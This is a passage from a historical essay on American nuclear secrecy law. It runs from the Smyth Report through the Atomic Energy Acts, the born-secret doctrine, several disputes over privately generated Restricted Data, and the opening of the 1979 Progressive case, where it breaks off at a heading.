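The decision to publish was still open on 2 August, when Groves and Conant spent two hours in Secretary of War Stimson's office trying to reassure him that the report would give the Soviet Union no vital secrets. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reprints what appears to be Stimson's diary entry. The report was too long for him to read, so he went over an outline. He wrote that its aim was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists", and that everyone would much prefer not to issue it if they could be sure of preventing such statements.

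The British also had to agree to publication, because they had contributed to the work. James Chadwick, the head of their scientific mission, could not see at first why anyone would publish such a report, and reading it alarmed him. Groves and Conant persuaded him that publishing it might be necessary to protect "the really essential facts of the project". He estimated that the report would save another country no more than three months.

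On 9 August, Bush, Conant, Groves, Stimson and others put the arguments to Truman. By Bush's account, the president looked at the ceiling, said he was sorry to have to decide such things, and told them to release the report.

### The sentence on reactor poisoning

The Army first printed only about a thousand copies. In September, Princeton University Press published its own edition of 60,000. That edition sold out on the day of publication, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

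Someone evidently had second thoughts about one sentence in the August version and cut it from the Princeton text. The sentence concerned poisoning, in which some of the fragments that fission leaves in a reactor absorb neutrons, lowering k and sometimes stopping the chain reaction. Smyth had written that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (a pile is a reactor). Groves had considered the subject a borderline secret. The sentence hardly seems to meet the tests for release, since the project's own physicists had not foreseen the problem and a college laboratory had no reactor in which to notice it.

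The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes, word for word, the sentence that edition had dropped. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet technical reader had studied the report in great detail and that the information was "most certainly" compromised. The translators might instead have started from the August text and updated it later, keeping the sentence without seeing its importance. But anyone who compared the editions closely would have seen exactly what the Americans regretted printing. The deletion could not have achieved much in any case, because the British government's 1945 edition and a 1947 American government reprint both included the sentence.

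### What the report gave Soviet readers

The Soviet translation was typeset by mid-November 1945 and came out on 30 January 1946 in about 30,000 copies, many of which went to scientists and engineers in the Soviet project. One copy reached a labour camp, where Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights. He later lectured on it from memory to a scientific society that prisoners had formed in a Moscow jail.

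American officials argued for years about how much damage the Smyth Report had done. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called its release a serious but authorized breach of security. Eisenhower, knowing that Smyth was in the room, said it had given away "too many details, to no useful purpose". Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that using the bomb had disclosed half of its scientific secrets and the Smyth Report half of the rest, leaving only engineering know-how. Quist, who reviewed the later releases, thinks the report was probably more valuable than any of them to countries seeking a bomb.

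The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel considers the Smyth Report accurate and useful for teaching, but says that other countries had to fill in the details themselves. He says the Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from the spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

These views are compatible, because the report and the stolen intelligence were useful for different things and reached different people. The report could not have helped much with weapon design, which Smyth had to leave out. It was more informative about which production methods had worked, and Shapin notes that Fuchs seems to have known little about making plutonium. Kurchatov could not show stolen documents to most of his colleagues, but any engineer could read the translation of the report. It probably confirmed most of what the few Soviet leaders who saw the intelligence already had, but it may have been the only overview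 available to the people who had to build the plants.

Chadwick's three months is the only estimate of the time saved, and it is weak evidence because he gave it before publication, while he was coming to accept the American position. Without the report, the Army would have had half a million people with no clear idea of what they could say, so publication should not be compared with complete silence. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt called the report's details invaluable to any country starting atomic work because they showed which approaches could succeed, but he thought publication wise on balance because these people needed guidance on what they could say.

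### The Tolman committee

The Smyth Report did not settle what to do with the project's thousands of wartime papers. Truman had barred the release of anything new, and Groves at first hoped that Congress would soon take over the problem. By late October 1945 he could see that this wouldn't happen soon, and scientists and contractors were pressing him to release their work. On 2 November he appointed a committee under Tolman to draft a policy. Its other members were Bacher, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Spedding and Urey, all leading scientists on the project. The committee reported in fifteen days.

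The physicist John Manley, who reviewed weapons papers under the resulting system, described the committee's work in *Physics Today* in 1950. The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could add to American security in the long term. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely "within the next five or ten years", but thought that the same control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. These figures were judgements, given without any calculation. The committee reasoned that secrecy becomes less useful as rivals make the same discoveries, and does more harm the longer a country's own scientists work without one another's results. Manley adds that all the members had felt the pressure of filling gaps in basic knowledge during the war, and that they wanted more trained people as well as more data.

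They sorted the project's information into three classes.

| Class | When to release it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Immediately | General instruments, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, medical research |
| II | Depending on how likely and how near war seemed | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, operation of production units, theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures, key technical achievements |

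The committee was willing to release more than Groves had allowed Smyth to publish. It put most of the chemistry and metallurgy of the sensitive materials in Class I, but kept the technology of using them in the other two classes. It put stockpile and production figures in Class III, partly for the constitutional reason that the president and Congress should decide whether to disclose them.

The members also considered and rejected two criteria. They would not release information merely because nobody could keep it secret, although they did favour release more if outsiders already knew it or could easily work it out. They also would not withhold a paper because publishing it might give unfair credit.

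Truman approved the plan in March 1946, and the first guide for reviewers followed on March 30. The guide was secret because a full list of what to hide would have outlined the project, and each reviewer got only the part he needed. The director of the organization a paper came from had to approve it, and then a scientific reviewer, before the Army's declassification office would release it.

At first the Army applied the guide so rigidly that anything not listed as releasable stayed secret. Manley objected in July that a guide should support the judgement of competent people, and the Army gave way. In August he and the three other senior reviewers went further than the committee had, telling Groves that nobody could keep facts of nature classified for long and that trying for even a year or two was bad for the country.

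The committee had also recommended freeing a few whole fields, so that scientists in them wouldn't need clearance for each paper. Officials recognized no such fields until September 1948, a delay Manley blames on a "panicky attitude" towards anything connected with the atom. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant.

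## The Atomic Energy Act and information secret from its creation, 1946 to 1954

While Tolman's committee and its reviewers sorted wartime papers, Congress debated who should control atomic energy in peacetime and what people could say about it. In October 1945 Truman had conceded that restricting scientific communication might seem drastic, but argued that the bomb "involves forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". On 1 August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to Quist, this Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting information.

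### The bill that tried to free basic science

The War Department had its own bill ready in October 1945, the May-Johnson bill, based on a draft by Bush and Conant. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition, objecting that the bill gave the military too much control and that its security rules were too strict.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December. It left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Basic information included theory and any achievable result, but not the technique for achieving it. The Smyth Report had drawn a similar line by stating that gaseous diffusion worked but not how to build the plant.

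The senators found this distinction hard to maintain. One witness told them in January 1946 that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Senator Johnson said he could not recall any scientist who thought military and peaceful uses could be separated. News of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States then increased worry that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information.

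In April the committee rewrote the bill. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the new version gave the military an official role through a liaison committee and added a "draconian" secrecy provision. The bill no longer distinguished basic from technical information, and the final Act controlled both.

### Three subjects and the words "all data"

The new provision covered "all data" on three subjects. The table compares the definition in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* with the 1954 revision.

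| Part of the definition | 1946 | 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Materials | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | "use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
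| Exception | Data the Commission decides it can release "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | Data the Commission has declassified or moved to another category |

The first part covers the bomb itself. The 1946 text didn't mention design, so someone could have argued that a sketch of a bomb nobody meant to build was not about manufacture. The 1954 text removed that doubt by adding design. The second part covers enrichment and the reactors that make plutonium. The third covers civilian power stations, so the law also applied to engineers with no interest in weapons. Congress changed "fissionable material" to "special nuclear material" in 1954 mainly to cover fuels for nuclear fusion, such as tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

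The phrase "all data" set no limit on who produced the information or how dangerous it was. In Restricted Data's *About the blog*, Wellerstein calls this breadth deliberate and notes that the phrase was not "all data created by the government". The definition also made no exception for facts already in print. Until the Commission decided otherwise, the definition, read literally, arguably covered even the number of neutrons per fission, which *Nature* had published in April 1939.

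The same section of the Act directed the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because science depends on the free exchange of ideas and criticism. But the definition of Restricted Data made the information it covered secret by default, so the Commission could follow this instruction only by releasing it.

### Secrecy without a decision

Most American secrets come under presidential executive orders. A new fact is open until an authorized official decides that it needs protection and classifies it. A later decision makes it public.

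Information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, without anyone deciding to classify it. An official must act to release it.

| | Executive order | Restricted Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the rules | The president | Congress |
| Status of a new fact | Open until an official classifies it | Secret if it meets the definition |
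| Officials must judge | Whether to classify it, and later whether to release it | Whether to release it |
| Fact produced privately | Outside the system unless the government owns or controls it | Inside the system |
| After declassification | Officials can sometimes classify it again | Officials long held that they could not |

The difference matters most for information that nobody has examined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers produce 5,000 results a year on the three subjects and officials can examine only 1,000. The other 4,000 would stay open under an executive order, even if some were dangerous, but the Act would keep them all secret, including the harmless ones.

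Quist attributes the concept to the fear that a new discovery might be so important to national security that it would need immediate control. The fear was reasonable, given that McMillan and Abelson's 1940 letter on neptunium had been published because nobody saw its importance in time. The drawback is that harmless results also stay secret until somebody gets round to declassifying them.

In practice, officials still have to decide whether a fact meets the definition, and they use classification guides for this, like the secret one of March 1946. They have also made exceptions. Under rules published in 1967 and 1972, research on most new methods of isotope separation can stay unclassified until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities.

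### Crimes, clearances and injunctions

The Act's main offence applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes it on with the required state of mind. The more serious version requires intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. The lesser version requires "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways.

Under the 1946 Act, someone who disclosed restricted data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. Someone who intended only to help a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine, and the "reason to believe" offence carried up to ten years and $10,000. Congress abolished the death penalty for these crimes in 1969. *Communication of Restricted Data*, the current section of the U.S. Code, sets a maximum of life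 imprisonment for the intentional offence and ten years for the "reason to believe" offence.

The wording covers an "advantage to any foreign nation" even if the nation is an ally or the United States is not harmed. But the person must have reason to believe that the data *will* be used in this way, which is more than a suspicion that it might be. Under the 1946 Act, prosecutors also needed the express direction of the Attorney General.

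The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* sets out the 1954 Act's separate offence for insiders. It applies to present and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees. They break the law if they knowingly tell an unauthorized person something they have reason to believe is Restricted Data, even if they mean no harm.

Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance. Under the 1946 Act, contractors had to promise in writing to give nobody access until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had approved the access. People who already had access under the Manhattan Project could keep it while they were being investigated.

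As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint. A judge decides before readers have seen the text, whereas in a criminal trial a jury would decide afterwards.

### The Pennsylvania manuscript

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania ran into the problem of private work before the Act passed. They had worked on radar during the war and had no connection with the bomb. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars on how bombs and reactors work, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report, and turned their notes into a book. They wanted to show that secrecy about science was futile. In the introduction they claimed that a physicist of any nationality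 could have learned the same things from the same sources.

One chapter outlined the principle of the Nagasaki bomb and used the word "implosion" for it. In 1946 even the word was taboo, and officials did not declassify the idea until 1951. The publisher's readers warned that the War Department would probably object to parts of the book. The authors held a press conference against scientific censorship and then sent the manuscript to the Department for comment.

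The book chapter was the first outside work that the Manhattan Project's declassification office had considered. John Manley and Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, reviewed it and saw that any precise objection would reveal which guesses were right. Bradbury urged the Department to say only that the book involved no project work.

Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed. William Hutchinson, the head of the declassification office, went to Philadelphia that July and accused the group of having seen secret reports, arguing that they could not otherwise have known the word "implosion". William Stephens, who led the group, replied that it was in the dictionary. The group agreed to drop the section if Groves would write that they were under no suspicion, but he never sent the letter.

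The new Act made the case harder because the Commission, when it took over in January 1947, had to ask whether the deleted section was Restricted Data. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, read the original chapter without knowing about the deletion. He feared that the commissioners might be criminally liable if they let it be published. If the section was Restricted Data, the Commission would also have to collect or destroy every copy of the original manuscript, and the authors had already sent out 30 or 40.

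Parsons also suspected that the authors had tested their guesses on physicists who had worked at Los Alamos, which he called an "unfair form of spying". Neither his suspicion nor Hutchinson's accusation came with evidence of a leak. But people who read only public material had no good way to prove where their ideas came from. They also couldn't check in advance whether an idea was secret, except by asking officials who had good reason not to answer.

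Wellerstein thinks the Act was vague about whether "all data" included work done outside the government, though many people at the time thought it did. The Act's drafters chose sweeping words, but they may not have foreseen that the government would use them to claim a private citizen's own ideas.

Such an oversight is plausible because in 1946 nearly all atomic information came from government facilities and the government owned nearly all the fissionable material, so the question of private work would seldom have come up. Congress did expect some private discoveries. The patent section of the 1946 Act gave "any person" who made a discovery useful in weapons or in producing fissionable material 60 days to describe it to the Commission, or longer if he had not yet realized that it was useful. But Congress may not have considered what would happen when somebody wanted to publish such a discovery.

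Government lawyers later argued, in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, that it was unsurprising for information to be "born classified", since Congress had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. The argument is stronger for factories than for ideas, because a physicist can do calculations without owning uranium.

### The break with Britain

The 1946 Act treated Britain like any other foreign country. It barred all exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This clause did not mention weapons, but the Act also made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. That would cover an American who gave the British such data to help them build a bomb.

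British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war. The online encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the rift caused by the Act's ban on sharing information as substantial. The British still had the knowledge they had already gained, and they tested their own bomb in October 1952. Fuchs had also passed information to the Soviet Union before the ban.

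Congress loosened the ban slightly in October 1951 with *Public Law 235*. The United States could now share information on refining uranium ore, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but not on weapons. Before each exchange the president needed a written recommendation from the National Security Council and had to find in writing that the exchange would not endanger the country. He also had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully informed.

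### The 1954 revision and Formerly Restricted Data

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. Neither was practical while reactor technology stayed secret, so Congress rewrote the law in August 1954. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) is formally the 1946 Act under a new name, and it is still in force with later amendments.

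In 1954 the secrecy rules stayed much the same, but release became easier. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could publish information only if this would not adversely affect national security. The new test was whether publication carried "undue risk". Suppose a reactor report would save American companies a year of work and a rival country a week. An official who applied the old test strictly would have had to withhold the report, but could release it under the new one because the benefit might justify the risk. The Commission also had to review Restricted Data continuously to find more information it could release.

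The 1954 Act also allowed more people to see information that stayed secret. The full "Q" clearance gave access to all levels of it. The Commission added a limited "L" clearance so that more people in industry could use material at the lowest level, Confidential.

The armed forces had to store, move and plan the use of nuclear weapons, but information about this was Restricted Data, which required a special clearance. The 1954 Act let the Commission and the Defense Department jointly remove information from that category if it mainly concerned the military use of weapons and they could protect it adequately as ordinary defence information. Military personnel could then see it with their normal clearances.

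Officials later named this category Formerly Restricted Data. Quist believes the first transfer came in June 1956. The name has confused many people because it sounds as though the information is now public, but it is still classified. The government can share it with other countries only under a formal agreement. To declassify it, both agencies must find that publication carries no "unreasonable risk", and if they disagree, the president decides.

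Under a similar provision, the Commission and the director of the CIA could jointly remove information about foreign atomic programmes from Restricted Data. This implies that foreign discoveries were Restricted Data to begin with, even though no American had produced them and the government might not know they existed.

### An uncleared student and a textbook

Suppose a physics student who has never had a clearance uses textbooks and published papers to work out a result about how a nuclear weapon works. The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data", including data from public sources, so her result is Restricted Data as soon as she has it, unless officials have already declassified it. She may not know this, and she can't check the guide because it is secret.

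She has committed no crime by working it out. Quist points out that the Act does not forbid generating Restricted Data, only passing it to unauthorized people. He adds that she might in theory lose the right to keep her own notes because she has no clearance.

Next she shows the result to her professor, who has no clearance either. This normally wouldn't be a crime, because she doesn't intend to harm the United States and has no reason to think he will use the result to help a foreign country. But if he once worked at Los Alamos, recognizes the result as secret and tells her it is right, he may be committing the insider offence.

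Publication is harder to judge. Anything in a journal can reach foreign weapons designers, so a prosecutor could argue that she had reason to believe publishing would help them. Her defense would be weaker if officials had warned her first. Officials could also ask for an injunction, but they would have to show that she was about to break the law, not merely that the result was secret.

Since 1998, regulations have required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, before the government classifies privately generated information as Restricted Data. This protects the student, but it fits badly with the idea that her result was secret all along, because the Secretary would then seem to have nothing to decide.

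Something similar happened in 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

It is unclear whether the Constitution allows any of this. The First Amendment protects speech and the press, and courts are especially reluctant to permit prior restraints. The government's best argument is that nuclear weapons are dangerous enough to justify an exception. That argument is easier to accept for a stolen blueprint than for a student's own reasoning, which doesn't draw on government secrets. Aftergood, in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), calls the policy of classifying private work "constitutionally questionable". By Quist's account, the government has only once gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused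 to comply, in the *Progressive* case of 1979. The government dropped that case before any appeals court had ruled.

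## Declassification for civil use and the law's reach over private research, 1950 to 2001

Congress passed the 1954 Act partly so that companies could build power reactors, but much of what they needed to know was still in secret reports. Over the next few years the Atomic Energy Commission released thousands of them. The Commission and its successors also applied the law to people and companies outside the government, including a magazine editor, a laser company and the developers of a new way to enrich uranium.

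### Reactor reports for industry

Before 1954, private companies could generally see Restricted Data only if they needed it for defence work. From 1951 the Commission let some firms join study teams, and by December 1954 there were eighteen. Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the 1954 Act encouraged commercial reactors but did not expressly let anyone see Restricted Data for commercial purposes. The Commission allowed such access in April 1955 by issuing access permits, which let the holder use data on civil atomic energy "in his business, trade or profession".

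A company's engineers also needed clearances. The limited "L" clearance required only a check of government records, but it covered nothing above Confidential. Moving a report from Secret to Confidential could therefore help a permit holder almost as much as releasing it.

The Commission did both. In October 1954 American, British and Canadian officials, who had coordinated their policies because of their shared wartime work, met at Harwell in England and agreed on which information to release or downgrade. In April 1955, 35 scientists and engineers from the Commission's contractors began reviewing secret reports at Oak Ridge. Quist gives the results of this review and the two that followed.

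| Review | Documents reviewed | Declassified | Lowered to Confidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports useful to industry, April 1955 to February 1956 | 30,773 | 10,916 (35%) | 8,574 (28%) |
| Technical reports, from February 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 (49%) | 5,297 (28%) |
| Papers held by 82 former contractors, to June 1958 | About 5,500 | About 4,500 (82%) | Unknown |

The share released rose partly because the reviewers were looking at different documents and partly because the rules had loosened. In December 1956 the Commission issued a guide that opened nearly all information on civilian reactors, and two months later it added some military reactor technology. It also released almost all the basic chemistry of preparing reactor fuel and processing it after use, except for certain details of military reactors and reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

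Countries extract plutonium from used fuel by processing it. Groves had kept this kind of chemistry out of the Smyth Report, but by January 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified. Quist notes that this technology could serve a weapons programme as well as a power industry.

Officials understood that helping a country build reactors also helped it build bombs, and the 1946 Act was based on that assumption. Under the 1954 Act, the United States would help other countries build reactors and rely on safeguards to stop them from diverting material to weapons. Quist concludes that the United States implicitly accepted the risk that some of them would build weapons anyway. In return, it expected to gain a reactor industry at home and fulfill Eisenhower's promise to share civil nuclear technology abroad. Companies could hardly have built and exported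 reactors while keeping the engineering secret, so most of the declassification followed from the decision to spread reactors.

### Geneva and controlled fusion

In August 1955 the United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. The Commission reviewed about 11,000 documents in connection with it, and much of the technical information the Americans presented came from the releases agreed at Harwell. Five years earlier, the Commission had still listed the 1946 Act's ban on sharing industrial information among its basic principles.

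Eisenhower had wanted to give industrial data to "friendly" nations. The Geneva papers went further, because any government could obtain a paper read at an international conference. Officials had in effect given up choosing who received this kind of information.

In January 1958 the United States and Britain approved a joint guide for declassifying research on controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei. On 30 August, two days before the second UN conference opened in Geneva, they announced there that they had declassified all of this research. (Quist puts both events in 1957, apparently by mistake, since the second conference met in 1958.) The Commission reviewed about 10,000 more documents for the conference.

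Fusion research had some bearing on weapons, because neutrons from a working fusion reactor could turn uranium-238 into plutonium. But nobody had built such a reactor, so there was no working method to reveal, and each country could learn from what the others had tried. Releasing fusion research was therefore probably less risky than releasing plutonium chemistry. The design of hydrogen bombs, which also use fusion, stayed secret.

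### Hans Bethe's article

The Commission had already intervened over fusion weapons in 1950. Truman decided that January to pursue a hydrogen bomb, and *Scientific American* began a four-part series about it. Louis Ridenour, who had told the Senate in 1946 that facts of nature make poor secrets, wrote the first article and condemned the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy". Hans Bethe, a Cornell professor who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote the second. It explained the physics of fusion and urged Truman to reconsider.

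Bethe had circulated a draft among colleagues, and the Commission saw it. In the historian Alfred McCoy's account, the Commission sent *Scientific American* a telegram forbidding publication when part of the issue had already been printed. Gerard Piel, the editor, asked for specific objections and was told that any details could compromise national security. The reviewers of the Pennsylvania physicists' manuscript had also been unwilling to give specifics in 1946. After a private meeting, the Commission agreed to let the article appear with some "ritual deletions". Bethe made four, according to an opinion article in *Scientific American*.

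That left 3,000 printed copies. Piel recalled that his colleague Donald Miller suggested burning them, because somebody might piece shredded pages back together. By Piel's account, the security officers agreed without noticing how the burning would look so soon after a war against the Nazis. On 20 March a Commission agent supervised the burning and had four printing plates melted down. Piel feared that someone at the Commission would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for Communists, so he told the *New York Times* himself. It ran the story on its front page on 1 April.

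Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reports Piel's statement that the deletions included information already in print. The Commission's case for removing it anyway depended on Bethe being the author. At about the same time, the Commission ordered its own scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, because doing so might imply official approval. A foreign reader might likewise have trusted a published claim more after seeing Bethe repeat it.

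Even so, the article could not have revealed how to build a working hydrogen bomb. By Wilson's account, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the key design concept only in 1951. Bethe was also careful about secrecy. Secrecy News quotes him as saying of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect", whereas the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved none. The burning did little for security, and newspaper readers across the country learned from it that the article had contained something the government wanted to hide.

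### KMS Fusion

As the Commission declassified more information, fewer private researchers had to worry about the law. By the end of 1972, only the weapons, isotope separation and naval propulsion programmes still had much classified information. The Commission could still intervene in private research close to these fields. In the mid-to-late 1960s, for instance, it asked four companies with access permits to stop their research on gas centrifuges, and they did.

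Laser fusion, which uses lasers to heat and compress a small target of fuel until its nuclei fuse, was harder to separate from weapons research. The governments had declassified fusion research in 1958, but that was before anyone had built a laser. Officials also thought some details of the targets would reveal information about nuclear weapons.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, became interested in the method in 1968, when the Commission asked him to attend a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. According to Scienceline (2015), the Commission showed no interest in his ideas, so he got money from the Defense Department for theoretical studies. When his computer simulations looked promising, he turned to Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a physicist and entrepreneur, who backed the work through what became KMS Fusion. Brueckner told the government about the work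 in October 1969.

He discussed this with Wellerstein in a 2008 interview for the American Institute of Physics. According to the AIP summary, he went to Commission headquarters to tell the director of classification about it, KMS tried to take out patents, and the Commission approved continuing the work. The approval did not allow him to publish. LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a blog history, states that officials justified classifying his method by pointing to his earlier work at Los Alamos, and that he could publish details only in the early 1970s, after John Nuckolls of the government's Livermore laboratory had published his own approach.

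KMS was a private company, but Brueckner had consulted for the Commission, as UC San Diego Library's *Keith A. Brueckner Papers* records, and the Defense Department had paid for his early studies. Officials had some reason to suspect that he was drawing on secret work, although nobody could easily separate what he had learned at Los Alamos from what he had thought of later. The Commission was a poor judge because its own laboratories were also working on laser fusion. If the blog is right about the order of publication, a government scientist published first while the government was holding back his competitor.

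KMS built its own laser and in 1974 published what the blog describes as the first evidence of laser-driven fusion. By 1976 it was working under a government contract. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser* (1978), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the company had fully complied with that contract and a second one in 1977. The government was then funding its new work, so officials no longer needed their power over private research to control it.

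### What happened to Phillips's design

John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb from public sources in 1976, had no such history with the government. He wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could," he said.

Zhang and Henderson state that the government classified Phillips's work, but this is hard to confirm. Quist lists the disputes over privately generated Restricted Data, from Bethe's article to the *Progressive* case, and does not mention Phillips. There may never have been a formal decision, since no rule required one in writing until 1998. An official who told Phillips that his paper was classified could simply have been stating the born-secret reading of the law. His design very probably fell within the Act's definition of Restricted Data.

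Classifying the paper would also have done little about the danger he was describing. If one student could produce a plausible design from library books, another could too, and the obstacle for both would be getting the plutonium. Oppenheimer had made a similar point when he wanted postwar controls to concentrate on materials.

### Laser enrichment and the 2001 decision

After the *Progressive* case of 1979, the government did not use the Atomic Energy Act to classify private work again until 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), a way to enrich uranium with lasers, since 1992. In 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*, published on 26 June 2001, announced that the Secretary of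 Energy had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data.

The notice is a few sentences long and does not identify the classified parts. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that officials were concerned because the process was reputedly cheaper than existing methods and could enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power stations. A department official called the decision "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. Secrecy might have suited them, since it also kept the details from competitors.

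This was the first use of the 1998 regulation, which the department had adopted after public-interest groups criticized the idea of classifying private work. The regulation reserves the decision to the Secretary or deputy secretary and requires a public notice each time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) requires the wording of the notice to protect both national security and the private party's interests. Outsiders can therefore learn that the government has used the power, but they can't judge from the notice whether it was right to.

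### The constitutional objection and the official reply

Officials cited the words "all data" in the Act's definition to justify their authority over private work. When officials come across new information, they decide whether it concerns one of the Act's three subjects and, if so, whether they can declassify it immediately. Neither decision depends on who produced the information or paid for it.

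Critics object that this restricts what people can say about their own ideas. Steven Aftergood, who wrote Secrecy News, gave the example of a citizen who scribbles an idea for a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could hypothetically claim the right to seize. He wrote that the only other law under which the government claims such control over private information is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which deals with patents. He added that no court had tested whether such laws are constitutional.

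The Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), the proposal that led to the 1998 regulation, stated the government's position. It traced the authority to Congress's definition of Restricted Data and held that only Congress could abolish the born-secret concept. It also argued that the concept had become much narrower in practice, because fifty years of declassification had reduced Restricted Data to parts of five areas, namely weapon design and use, production of weapons and their materials, laser fusion and similar methods, military reactors, and isotope separation. Officials would also have to identify a specific risk before classifying anything new.

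This answers the complaint that the law is impossibly broad more convincingly than it answers the complaint about free speech. The department showed that Congress had given it the power, but not that the First Amendment allowed Congress to do so, and promising to use the power sparingly doesn't settle the constitutional question. The department's own staff also had doubts about the policy. A working group that began a review in 1990 recommended changing the Act to remove privately generated information from the Restricted Data category.

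The courts had little opportunity to decide because nearly everyone cooperated. Bethe and Brueckner had both worked on secret government projects, and the centrifuge companies depended on permits from the Commission. Piel threatened to challenge any further censorship in the Supreme Court, but only after his magazine had made the deletions. In 1979 the editors of *The Progressive* refused to make any deletions.

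## The Progressive hydrogen bomb case of 1979

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned an article on nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland's article described how a hydrogen bomb works, and in March 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine from printing it. Court orders blocked the article for about six months. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) calls this the longest prior restraint on a publication in American history. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two co-authors were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which did not design weapons, and they sided with the magazine on most of the legal issues.

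### Morland's research

Morland had been an Air Force officer and a commercial pilot, and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that he originally wanted a picture of the bomb for a slide show. He planned to label each main part with the logo of the company that made it, so that audiences would see the industry behind the weapon.

In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei, and the secret was how it does so. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had criticized the secrecy around the bomb in a 1976 book but held back one "truly central technological fact", the idea that Teller and Ulam worked out in 1951. According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*, Morland thought the omission undermined York's argument and set out to find the fact himself.

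The encyclopedias Morland checked gave different explanations, so he knew some were wrong. Teller wrote one of the articles and Hans Bethe wrote another. Both texts were vague, but each came with a broadly correct drawing. The government later argued that the secret had three essential elements, and by Morland's account the drawings showed one of them. He spent months working out the other two. He interviewed Department of Energy officials, toured weapons factories and museums, read the *Congressional Record*, and asked physicists with no access to the secret whether his guesses were plausible. DeVolpi and colleagues say the research took six months, and Wellerstein says it took two years. The estimates may differ because Morland had started before he began working with the magazine.

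Morland wanted to show that bomb secrets were a hoax and to draw the public into decisions about nuclear arms. He and the editors thought controls should focus on nuclear materials. They also knew that the conflict between the First Amendment and the Atomic Energy Act was unresolved, and Morland says they were willing to provoke a test case.

### From the draft to the injunction

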